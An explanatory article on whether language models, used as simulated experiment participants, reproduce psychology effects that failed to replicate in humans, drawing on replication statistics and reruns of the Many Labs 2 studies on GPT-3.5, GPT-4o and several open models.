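# Do language models reproduce human biases that failed to replicate in humans?

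## Failed replications and how they can test a language model

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as overvaluing what one already owns or changing a decision when the same options are described in different words. Psychologists have documented such biases in experiments for over half a century, and several of the experiments became famous outside the field. Other researchers have since repeated many of them with new and larger groups of people, and a good share of the effects did not reappear. More recently, researchers have begun to run the same experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to interpret the answers as if people had given them.

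Language models are trained on text that includes psychology papers and textbooks, with their methods and results, as well as ordinary writing by people who may have the biases in question. When a model answers as a biased person would, it could have learned to do so from either kind of text. Published results usually match how people behave, so the answer reveals little about which source the model learned from. When an effect has failed to replicate, the original results and people's behavior differ, so researchers can test which one the model's answers match.

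A bias experiment typically gives two groups the same decision in two versions that differ in one detail that ought not to matter. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as its example. In that study, 181 people imagined a shopping trip and considered whether they would travel twenty minutes to another store to save $5 on one of the items. The item cost $15 in one version and $125 in the other. People were more willing to travel for the $15 item, although the saving and the trip were the same. Because experimenters assign the versions at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear gap between their answers suggests that the changed detail caused it. Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated 28 published studies, later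 gave 7,228 people the same choice, with the prices raised to $30 and $250 and the saving to $20, and found the same tendency.

A direct replication runs a study again with the same method and new participants, usually many more of them. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, give a strict definition in which the replicating scientist tries to avoid any change, even in the time of day. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, point out that nobody can fully do this because the people, the place and the year always differ. They prefer to call a study a replication if any outcome, positive or negative, would count as evidence about the earlier claim. By that standard, many so-called conceptual replications, which test the same idea by another method, do not qualify, because the researchers would not lose confidence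 in the idea if the result were negative. Direct replications are also more practical for work with language models because they keep the original materials, so researchers can give a model much the same text that participants read in both human studies.

### Small samples and publication bias

Understanding how a published finding can later fail to replicate requires a measure of effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual answers. Suppose two groups rate their willingness to make a trip from 1 to 7. One group averages 4.6, the other 4.0, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Then d = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap a lot, and a random member of the higher group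 would outscore a random member of the lower group only about 64% of the time.

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty when the true effect is zero. The power of a study is its chance of reaching significance when the effect is real. Power depends heavily on the number of participants. The rule of thumb of 30 people per group gives only 48% power for a medium effect, according to *Meaningful Associations Redux*. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) calculate in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* that a study of a small true effect (d = 0.2) needs 394 people per group to reach 80% power, and that 63 per group give only 20%.

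Low power hides real effects and also exaggerates the ones that studies detect. With 63 people per group, a difference passes the significance test only if the observed d is about 0.35 or more. If the true value is 0.2, every study of that size that detects the effect must overstate it by at least three quarters. Jaksic and colleagues simulated a very large number of such studies to measure the average exaggeration. For a true effect of 0.5, significant results overestimated the difference by an average factor of 2.12 at 20% power and 1.13 at 80% power.

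If every study were published, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. But journals tend to publish positive results, and this publication bias makes effects look larger and more common than they are. Authors add to the bias when they leave negative results unpublished, or try several analyses and report only the one that gave a positive result.

Registered Reports help show the size of the distortion, because the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Still,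 96% is hard to believe as a complete record. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the 48% power of the thirty-per-group design would produce positive results only about half the time. Effect sizes show a similar pattern. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz, who found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the rest.

### How often published findings survive

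The most recent broad count comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, in *Nature*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals across business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They tested 274 claims from 164 of these papers against independent data, though cost and the availability of willing teams influenced which replications went ahead. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the work, also describes a separate SCORE effort to have people and machines forecast which claims would hold up (*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

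The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 9.7%. Psychology was close to the overall success rate, at 49.0% of 58 papers. Counting each claim separately, instead of weighting by paper, raises the overall rate to 55.1%.

SCORE also compared effect sizes using Pearson's r, which measures association from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, Cohen's d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so the typical published effect looks medium (d of about 0.52) and the typical replicated effect is small (about 0.20). A researcher who trusted the published size and recruited 63 people per group, expecting 80% power, would have only 20% power if the true d were 0.2, according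 to Jaksic and colleagues.

Part of the decline was inevitable because SCORE tested only positive claims, and a sample of positive claims contains more effects overestimated by chance than underestimated. Tyner and colleagues collected every outcome, significant or not, from 200 papers. Of these 3,066 results, 89.6% were significant, so most of the selection had already happened by the time the papers were published.

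### Why a failed replication leaves room for doubt

A failed effect here means a published effect that a large direct replication did not find. Such an effect is doubtful, but it may still exist.

A replication result that misses significance is compatible with a small effect as well as with none. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original ones, but the original estimates were probably too large. The median replication had 545 participants. If the true r is 0.10, a study of that size will reach significance only about 65% of the time, so some of the failed replications probably missed real effects.

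Whether a replication counts as successful also depends on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to the same data and obtained success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined how such criteria behave at the sample sizes SCORE used, and concluded that one original study and one replication often do not provide enough information to decide whether the replication succeeded. When they pooled each original with its replication, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect for between 59.2% and 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Some of those methods use the original result without correcting it, which makes the evidence for an effect look stronger, but even the lower figure exceeds the 49% that replicated by the usual criterion.

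Finally, the second study may differ from the first in a way nobody has yet recognised as important. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed with frogs that nerves act on the heart by releasing a chemical, and who received a Nobel Prize in 1936. Later attempts to repeat his experiment failed, including some of his own. He had originally used winter frogs, and the later attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond much less to the chemical. A psychological effect could in principle depend similarly on the country, the decade or the kind of participant, but anyone who proposes such a condition after a failed replication needs a new experiment to support it.

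Larger replications leave less doubt about an effect. In a two-group comparison with several thousand people, like the Many Labs 2 run of the discount question, the margin of error on d is about ±0.05. If a replication of that size estimates the effect at zero, the effect could still exist under the conditions of the study, but it would have to be tiny. Effects that failed in replications this large are the useful ones for testing a model, because the human result is known fairly precisely.

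### How a model becomes a participant

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer an experiment as a person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which the researcher gives the model some background characteristics of a person, then the text of one experimental condition, and asks how such a person would respond. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) instead presents each prompt as an unfinished record of the experiment. One prompt introduces a Ms. Olson, shows the sentence she has to judge and stops just before her judgment, which the model supplies. Saynova and colleagues gave their models the questions from the original study with a lettered answer scale and asked for a single letter.

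A single answer from a language model is of little use, because an experiment needs a distribution of answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Saynova and colleagues collected 1,000 answers for each experimental setup.

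The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. In the standard method, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives option A a probability of 80% and option B 20%, those probabilities are unchanged at T = 1. Option A rises to about 94% at T = 0.5 and is drawn almost every time at T = 0.1. At T = 1.5 it falls to about 72%. Option A remains the most likely answer at all these temperatures, but the answers vary more as the temperature rises.

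This matters because the spread of the answers is the denominator of Cohen's d. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.2 gave d = 0.5. If a model produces the same gap with a standard deviation of only 0.15, d is 4. Saynova and colleagues ran their models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and had this problem at the two lowest settings, where twelve effect sizes were above 4.0 and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human studies exceeded 2.0. When a model gave the same answer every time, they could not calculate d because the standard deviation was zero. At high temperatures, models sometimes returned characters that were not on the answer scale, and the team dropped any study in which this happened for a fifth of the answers.

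Turning up the temperature only adds noise around one set of probabilities, whereas a human sample contains people who differ from one another. Silicon sampling tries to supply these differences by giving each simulated participant a different persona, such as an age, sex and political view. Aher and colleagues used only surnames and titles. For the "digital twins" that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers put one real person's interview transcripts or past survey answers in the prompt. But studies reviewed in *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that models tend to give similar answers across personas, so they still understate the variety of a real sample.

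The last step is to run the original study's statistical test on the simulated answers. Saynova and colleagues counted an effect as present if it was significant and pointed in the original direction, the rule Many Labs 2 applied to people. But with 1,000 answers per condition, a d of 0.09 is already significant, and researchers can make even smaller effects significant by generating more answers. A thousand answers from one model are also not equivalent to answers from a thousand separate people. For this reason, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, treats his 41,904 trials as grouped model calls instead of independent samples. So the direction of an effect and its rough size at a sensible temperature are better guides than the p-value.

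Researchers can also fool themselves by rewriting a prompt until the expected bias appears, which is equivalent to trying analyses until one gives the expected result. To avoid this, Aher and colleagues adjusted their prompts only until the model reliably answered in a valid format, and did so before looking at any outcomes.

### Three accounts of why a model shows an effect

Suppose a model, tested with proper care, gives the biased answer. There are three main accounts of why.

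The literature account holds that the model has learned how published studies turned out. This premise is well supported. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Experiments are not questionnaires, but a famous experiment leaves at least as many traces in print. The account also requires that the model act on what it has read when it plays a participant, and the evidence for this is weaker. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to state which way the results of 30 classic social experiments went, then had simulated participants go through the same scenarios. On a score for matching the human direction, the best model reached 0.847 when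 it stated the result and 0.453 when its participants had to produce it. Many of these scenarios involve several participants reacting to each other, so errors can build up more than they would with a single question. The gap is still large, and it means that a model can state a finding correctly without reproducing it as a participant.

According to the behaviour account, human-written text carries real regularities in how people behave. People who would cross town to save $20 on a cheap item but not on an expensive one also write shopping advice, reviews and complaints. A model that learns to continue such text could learn the pattern even if the 1981 paper were not in its training data. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) takes this view, describing the frequent agreement between models and people as consistent with training on large amounts of human-written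 text. The account requires only that the pattern carries over. The process that produces it in the model may have nothing in common with the process in a person, a caution that *Representation Without Control* raises about all such experiments.

The prompt account holds that the wording of the prompt pushes the model's answer, whatever people do or papers report. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), GPT-3.5, an older model, identified as a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as a liberal in 99.3% when the order of the answer options was reversed. No population of people behaves like that, and no paper reports that one does. Newer models are steadier, but wording still matters. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), models' answers diverged from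 people's when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

Bose divides the possibilities somewhat differently, using the example of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. A model that conforms might be generally susceptible to social pressure, might have recognised the experiment and be producing the behaviour expected of a subject, or might be repeating memorised response rates. The last two explanations require the study to be in the training text, so they fall under the literature account. Bose proposes running each experiment in its textbook form and in an invented form with the same structure, each with and without naming the effect in the prompt.

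The table sets out what one should see under each account.

| If this account is right | Effect that replicated | Failed effect | Experiment nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | The model shows the effect | The model shows the effect, because the original paper reported it | No result to recall; at best a guess from similar published studies |
| Behaviour | The model shows the effect | Little or no effect, as in the replication | The model does what people turn out to do |
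| Prompt | Depends on wording and answer order | Depends on wording and answer order | Depends on wording and answer order |

The literature and behaviour accounts make the same prediction for effects that replicated in humans, so a model's agreement with that prediction can't distinguish them. As a rough illustration, if a model would show a replicated effect with probability 0.9 under either account, seeing the effect multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and even a hundred such results leave the odds unchanged. If the model would show a failed effect with probability 0.9 under the literature account but 0.2 under the behaviour account, seeing that effect multiplies the odds in favour of the literature account by 4.5, and seeing three separate failed effects multiplies them by about 90. A high score on well-established findings is good evidence against the prompt account if it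 persists when the prompts are reworded, but it is no evidence on whether the model has learned from papers or from people.

Failed effects are harder to interpret in practice than in the table, because a recent model's training text may contain the replication as well as the original. If the failure became well known, a model that has learned the literature could correctly report no effect, just as a model that has learned how people actually behave would. The outcome depends on how much has been written about each result. The classic induced-compliance experiment on cognitive dissonance, for example, was in textbooks for decades before 39 laboratories failed to replicate it. A model may also show no effect because it refuses to answer or gives identical answers in both conditions, so a null result fits several explanations. It is stronger evidence if a model shows a failed effect under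 several wordings and at a size well above what the replication allows, because that is hard to explain if the model has learned only how people actually behave.

Testing a model on unpublished experiments avoids the problem of replications in the training text, because neither the original study nor a replication has been published. Researchers usually ensure that an experiment is new to the model by checking that it was unpublished at the training cutoff, the date after which nothing published could have entered the model's training text. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers can instead train their own model or use one whose developers have released the training data. Developers of the strongest commercial models generally do not release this data, so researchers testing those models must rely on the cutoff date. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies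 comparing models with human participants tested the models on new scenarios.

Even a new experiment usually resembles published ones. A model trained on hundreds of studies of discounts could make a good guess about the result of the next one, and on the literature account it would seem to understand shoppers when it was only drawing on those studies. The most informative new experiments are those in which people behave in ways that earlier papers would not lead a reader to expect.

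## Many Labs 2 rerun on language models

Three teams have given language models the experiments from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018). The project repeated studies of 28 published effects with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. One of these studies was the discount question, which it repeated with 7,228 people. The researchers chose the effects from more than 100 nominations, favouring studies that were short, simple in design, widely cited and possible to run in a web browser. Because they did not choose at random, the share that replicated is not an estimate for psychology as a whole.

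Before collecting data, the Many Labs 2 team asked the original authors for materials and advice, sent the protocols to peer reviewers and registered the analyses. They split the effects into two sets of about half an hour each and gave one set to each of 125 samples of participants, so most effects had around 7,000 participants. At the usual significance threshold, 15 of the 28 effects were significant in the original direction, and 14 of those also passed a much stricter threshold (p < .0001). The other 13 were null or reversed. The median effect size (d) was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

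Klein and colleagues also used the many samples to check whether the failed effects depended on where or with whom they ran the study. Effect sizes varied far more between effects than between samples. When an effect was null overall, typically more than 90% of the individual samples showed no significant effect either. One original study had asked its questions at the start of the session, so they looked separately at the 470 people who saw those questions first. The effect was zero in that group too.

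The language models in the first two reruns accepted only text. Both teams left out the same 14 of the 28 studies, which used pictures, fonts, handwriting, comparisons between countries or some other feature that did not carry over. The table lists the 14 they kept. Two of these compared correlations instead of averages, so their effect size is Cohen's q, the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation. A negative number means the effect went in the opposite direction from the original.

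| Effect | Published claim | Original | Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A harmful side effect seems more intentional than a helpful one | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Trolley | Diverting a trolley to save five people seems more acceptable than pushing a man in front of it | 2.50 | 1.35 |
| False consensus, TV commercial | People who would agree to appear in a commercial expect more others to agree | 0.99 | 1.18 |
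| False consensus, traffic ticket | People who would pay a fine expect more others to pay it | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Scarf and coat | A $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Discount | People travel further for $5 off a cheap item than off an expensive one | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Moral foundations | Conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity | 0.52 | 0.29 |
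| Tempting fate | Students who have not prepared think the teacher is more likely to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Consumers | Calling people "consumers" lowers trust that others will save water | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Orderly nature | Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue their goals | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Movie-star kiss | A kiss from a film star gains appeal over $50 when both are unlikely | 0.74 | −0.08 |
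| Custody | People both award and deny custody more often to the parent with extreme traits | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| Question order | Asking about a relationship first ties it more closely to overall life satisfaction | q = 0.48 | q = −0.07 |
| Disgust | Disgust-prone people think a director meant to encourage gay kissing | q = 0.70 | q = 0.05 |

The first nine effects replicated, and both teams treat the last five as failed. The original studies of those five had only 40 to 170 participants, and several barely reached significance.

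The disgust study is a borderline case. The original study found that proneness to disgust was more strongly associated with judgements of intent when the video showed gay kissing than when it showed kissing in general. Many Labs 2 found a tiny difference in the same direction (p = .02), the only effect to pass the usual significance threshold but miss the strict one. The average judgement of intent did not differ between the two versions. Both model reruns classified the study as a failure based on that average, but Klein and colleagues count it among their 15 successes by the usual threshold.

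The selection also left models with a set of nine successes and five failures, whereas the full project split about evenly, and this affects how impressive a model's score looks. Of the 14 excluded studies, five replicated and nine were among the project's 13 clear failures. Those nine include claims that a hard-to-read font improves reasoning, that a phone called P97 seems likely to sell better than one called P17, that a longer line on an organisation chart makes a manager look more powerful, and that copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more appealing.

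### GPT-3.5 and the "correct answer" effect

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* reported the first rerun. The researchers preregistered their analysis and collected about 1,000 answers for each of the 14 studies from a version of GPT-3.5 at its default temperature of 1.0. That model is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, though later models have the same problems in milder form.

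They could analyse only eight studies as planned. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of the eight and the Many Labs 2 result in three. The traffic-ticket and scarf effects appeared in the original studies, in Many Labs 2 and in the model. The model's custody result matched only the original, and its orderly-nature result matched only Many Labs 2. In the other four studies, the model matched neither. Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight original results.

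Of the five effects that failed to replicate in humans, GPT-3.5 showed only the custody effect, but much more strongly than people did in the original 1993 study. In that study, 64% of people asked to award custody chose the parent with extreme traits, and 55% of people asked to deny custody chose that same parent. These percentages add up to 119%, but would add up to 100% if choices were consistent. The sum was 93% in Many Labs 2 and 195.8% for GPT-3.5, which chose that parent in 95.8% of runs when asked to award custody and in every run when asked to deny it.

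The other four failed effects did not appear, though for different reasons:

- Orderly nature had no significant effect (d = 0.06), as in the large human replication.
- Disgust ran the other way, with the model judging the director's act less intentional when the kissing was gay (d = −0.58).
- Question order made no significant difference, but the answers were unlike those of any human sample. Runs that reported a happier relationship tended to report a less satisfying life, with correlations of −0.45 and −0.49. In Many Labs 2 the correlations were 0.38 and 0.44.
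- The movie-star kiss gave no usable result, because every run in both conditions chose the kiss.

GPT-3.5 showed only one of the five effects that failed to replicate, so it was not following the published literature here. Its results also differed from people's. Among the replicated effects it could be scored on, it missed the effect of the word "consumers", and on tempting fate it showed a large effect in the wrong direction (d = −2.49, against 0.18 in people).

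The movie-star result is an example of what the researchers call the "correct answer" effect, in which the model answers a question of taste or opinion almost identically every time, as if it had one right answer. They set the threshold at 99% of runs, and six of the 14 studies met it. Five of those six were effects that had replicated in people. On the discount question, for example, all 1,040 runs chose to travel to the other store, whichever item was discounted there. In Many Labs 2, 49% of people would make the trip for a discount on the cheap item and 32% for one on the expensive item.

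A study could be excluded from the analysis for this reason even when the model's answers differed in the same direction as people's. In the trolley study, 36% of runs accepted diverting the trolley and none accepted pushing the man, compared with 71% and 17% of people. The planned statistic requires some variation in the answers to both scenarios, so the study is not included in the 37.5%.

To test whether the uniform answers reflected a settled view, the team reversed the order of the answer options. Six of nine uniform answers still appeared in at least 90% of runs. The other three changed, including the political self-description, which went from conservative to liberal. In the side-effects study, GPT-3.5 at first gave the company chairman maximum blame for harm and maximum praise for help in over 99% of runs. When the options were reversed, 94% of runs still gave maximum blame, but 96%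 gave no praise. People blame much more than they praise, averaging 6.03 for blame and 2.54 for praise on a seven-point scale. Whether GPT-3.5 appeared to share this tendency depended on the order of the options.

In the kiss study, an order effect could be mistaken for agreement with people. With the cash listed first, every run still preferred a certain kiss to certain cash, but only 54% preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the cash. People in Many Labs 2 also chose the kiss slightly less often when it was unlikely (47%) than when it was certain (51%). The model's gap is in the same direction, but it is more than ten times as large and disappears when the kiss is listed first.

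The researchers tested whether the answers were uniform because the prompts described no particular person. For the trolley question, they told the model to answer as someone with a random sex, age, religion, ethnicity and level of education. In all 982 runs, which covered 384 combinations of these traits, the model answered that pushing the man is wrong. They suggest that the uniformity may come from the original training text, from the later tuning that made the model follow instructions, or from changes OpenAI made to inputs and outputs. They could not tell which, because OpenAI had not published the details.

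### How near-identical answers inflate an effect

When all the answers are identical, there is no effect size to calculate. Nearly identical answers are more misleading because they produce an effect size that looks like very strong evidence, as in the scarf-and-coat study.

People in Many Labs 2 rated the scarf's giver 5.50 for generosity and the coat's giver 4.61, a gap of 0.89 points. The standard deviations were 0.89 and 1.34. The square root of the average of their squares is about 1.14, so the effect size is d = 0.89 / 1.14 = 0.78.

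GPT-3.5 gave averages of 5.97 and 3.99, a gap of 1.98 points, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.26. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.22, so d is about 9.2 (9.25 in the published calculation, which used unrounded figures). If the model's answers had been as spread out as people's, the same gap would give d = 1.98 / 1.14 = 1.7. The model favoured the scarf about 2.2 times as strongly as people do, measured in scale points. The rest of the twelvefold difference in d comes from the narrow spread of its answers.

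Saynova and colleagues recorded d = 21.6 for GPT-4o on the side-effects question at a temperature of 0.5. Many Labs 2 found d = 1.75 for the same question in humans, on a seven-point scale with a combined standard deviation of 1.82. The largest possible gap between means on that scale is six points, so d could not exceed 3.3 with the human standard deviation. A d of 21.6 requires a standard deviation of 0.28 or less, which is roughly what results when 92% of answers are identical and the rest are one point away.

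A narrow spread in a model's answers also makes a small but consistent difference highly statistically significant, even if it is a fraction of a scale point that nobody would notice in people.

Raising the temperature helps only partly. At 1.0, GPT-4o still had d = 10.39 on the side-effects question. On the scarf and coat question it had d = −8.69, rating the more expensive coat as the more generous gift. GPT-3.5, from the same company, had an effect in the opposite direction at the same temperature (d = +9.25). Neither value indicates how strong a bias a person with that view would have. The gap in scale points, compared with the human gap, is easier to interpret.

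### Four later models and a baseline

Saynova and colleagues asked whether a study is more likely to replicate in people if a model shows an effect when it answers the study's questions. They ran the same 14 studies on GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B), with 1,000 answers for each setup. All four models are now old, and whether stronger ones would do better is an open question.

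They treated each model's result as a prediction. If the model showed the original effect, the prediction was that the study replicates, and if not, that it fails. They then scored the predictions against Many Labs 2 with three measures. Precision is the share of the effects shown by the model that had replicated in people. Recall is the share of replicated effects that the model showed. F1 combines the two:

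F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The headline result was an F1 of 0.77 for Mistral at a temperature of 1.0. F1 alone doesn't show how the model did on the effects that failed to replicate in people, but the counts can be worked out from the published figures. On 11 usable studies, Mistral had a precision of 0.83 (5/6) and a recall of 0.71 (5/7), which means seven of the 11 effects had replicated in people and Mistral showed five of them. It also showed one of the four failed effects, the disgust effect.

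At the same temperature, GPT-4o showed two of the six effects that replicated in humans and three of the four that failed (orderly nature, the movie-star kiss and disgust). Its precision on these 10 studies was therefore 0.40 (2/5) and its recall 0.33 (2/6). The table gives the same reconstruction for all four models at a temperature of 1.0, and the F1 of always predicting "it replicates" on the same studies.

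| Model | Replicated effects shown | Failed effects shown | F1 | F1 of always predicting "replicates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The rule in the last column predicts that every study replicates, so it needs no model. Nine of the 14 studies replicated, which gives the rule a precision of 9/14 = 0.64, a recall of 1, and F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 1 / 1.64 = 0.78, as good as the headline result. This baseline is high because many of the Many Labs 2 studies that failed to replicate used pictures or other materials and were not in the test. In a set where half the effects fail, the same rule would have an F1 of 0.67.

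F1 somewhat understates the models' performance because it ignores correct predictions that a study will fail, even though a tool for spotting doubtful findings needs to make them. Mistral predicted 8 of the 11 outcomes correctly and the rule predicted 7, but a lead of one study is weak evidence. If Mistral's six positive results had been spread at random over the 11 studies, at least five would have matched replicated effects about one time in five. This setting also had the best F1 of those with more than five usable studies, and the researchers tried 15 settings in all.

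Some of the effects counted for Mistral were very small. Its scarf-and-coat effect, which counted as a success, was d = 0.10 (p = .019), compared with 0.78 in people. Its disgust effect, which counted as an error, was d = 0.11 (p = .013). Both were barely significant with 1,000 answers, and slightly fewer answers could have removed either one from the tally.

Another scoring choice favours the models on failed effects. When a model gave the same answer every time, so that no effect size existed, Saynova and colleagues counted the study as a failure to replicate. They reasoned that the model did produce a sample, and the sample did not support the original claim. But under this rule a model that answered "A" to every question would correctly predict all five failures. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral had no calculable effect in nine of the 14 studies. Its precision was still 1.0, because the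 only two effects it showed in the original direction had replicated in humans, while its recall was 0.22. The researchers cite high precision as a sign that models can recognise non-replicable results, but it comes partly from this rule.

The summary scores also appear to leave out the question-order study. In each of the 12 settings where the detailed results include that study, the summary covers one study fewer than the detailed results. This does not change any F1 score, because no model showed the original effect in that study.

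The next table gives effect sizes for the five effects that failed to replicate in humans, for all the models tested so far at a temperature of 1.0. "Shown" means the effect was significant and in the original direction.

| Failed effect | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly nature | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10, shown | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
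| Movie-star kiss | −0.08 | identical answers | 0.37, shown | 0.01 | identical answers | 0.00 |
| Disgust (average judgement) | −0.02 | −0.58 | 0.46, shown | no result | no result | 0.11, shown |
| Question order (q) | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.18 | no result |
| Custody | −0.13 | 2.11, shown | −15.73, not significant | −0.84 | −0.16 | −4.66 |

The four later models together showed 14 of 29 replicated effects and 4 of 14 failed ones, and disgust was the only failed effect that appeared in more than one model. These results don't fit the literature account, which predicts that a model would show failed effects about as often as replicated ones, and that different models would show much the same failed effects because they learned from overlapping text. On custody, GPT-3.5's result matched the 1993 paper, while Llama, Qwen and Mistral had significant effects in the opposite direction,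 as people did in Many Labs 2.

These results do not establish the behaviour account either, because Many Labs 2 appeared in 2018 and its negative results could have been in the training text of all these models. The models also missed about half of the effects that people reliably show, including the scarf and coat effect, which is one of the strongest in the set. In Many Labs 2, people who imagined receiving the scarf gave a higher average rating for generosity than a separate group who imagined receiving the more expensive coat. GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen all rated the coat as more generous.

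GPT-4o comes closest to what the literature account predicts for failed effects, and its movie-star result fits best. The effect was significant at all three temperatures, with effect sizes of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.37, each well above the Many Labs 2 range of −0.13 to −0.03. But the researchers used only one wording, and GPT-4o failed to reproduce four of the six replicated effects, which a model drawing on published results should have reproduced easily. The orderly-nature effect was small (d = 0.10, p = .033) and not significant at a temperature of 0.5.

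The disgust effect was negative for GPT-3.5 and for Qwen at lower temperatures, but positive for GPT-4o and Mistral. Saynova and colleagues report that models sometimes refused to answer this question because of its subject, and that value-laden questions often produced refusals or lopsided answers. Developers tune how models handle such topics, so the answers may reflect this tuning more than psychology papers or human behaviour.

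Temperature could also reverse an effect. On tempting fate, Llama had d = −4.42 at a temperature of 0.1, −0.21 at 0.5, 0.17 at 1.0 and 0.24 at 1.5. GPT-4o reversed in the other direction, from 0.18 at 0.5 to −0.17 at 1.0. This can happen because less likely answers, which models rarely give at low temperatures, may lean differently in the two conditions. A researcher who tested Llama at only one temperature would have found either the human effect or its opposite, depending on the setting.

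### Adding personas

In the third rerun, Wong and Maier tried to make the simulated participants differ from one another. Their 2026 conference abstract, *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, reports pilot results from several commercial and open models. They compared plain prompts with silicon sampling, whose personas included demographic traits and psychological ones, among them the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

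With personas, the average variance of the answers was 2.4 times larger than with plain prompts, a much clearer improvement than demographic details alone produced for GPT-3.5 on the trolley question. The increase is still small compared with the inflation in the earlier examples. A variance 2.4 times larger means a standard deviation about 1.5 times larger, so if the gap between the means stayed the same, GPT-3.5's d of 9.25 on the scarf and coat would fall only to about 6.

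Agreement with Many Labs 2 also improved, but mostly on the effects that had replicated. The percentages in the abstract fit these counts:

| | Replicated effects that matched Many Labs 2 | Failed effects that matched Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With personas | 5 of 9 (55.6%) | 1 of 7 (14.3%) |
| Without personas | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |

This seems to contradict Saynova and colleagues, though the two studies may define a match differently. Their models usually did not show the failed effects. At a temperature of 1.0, they agreed with Many Labs 2 on 10 of 14 failed effects, compared with 1 of 7 here. A model that follows the published literature would produce the pattern in the pilot, matching people where the original finding was right and differing from them where it was wrong.

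Saynova and colleagues checked only whether the model showed the original effect, so for an effect that failed to replicate in people, they counted both a null result and a reversed one as agreement with people. Wong and Maier call a study replicated when the new result matches the original in significance and direction. If they compared models with Many Labs 2 in the same way, a model would agree with people only if it gave a null result where people did and a significant reversal where people did.

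The detailed results from the earlier reruns show how much this matters. For the four later models at a temperature of 1.0, with the question-order study included, 13 of 17 results on failed effects agree with Many Labs 2 under the loose rule and 9 of 17 under the strict one. For GPT-3.5, 3 of 4 agree under the loose rule and 1 of 4 under the strict one. That strict rate is not far from the pilot's, even though GPT-3.5 showed only one failed effect in the original direction.

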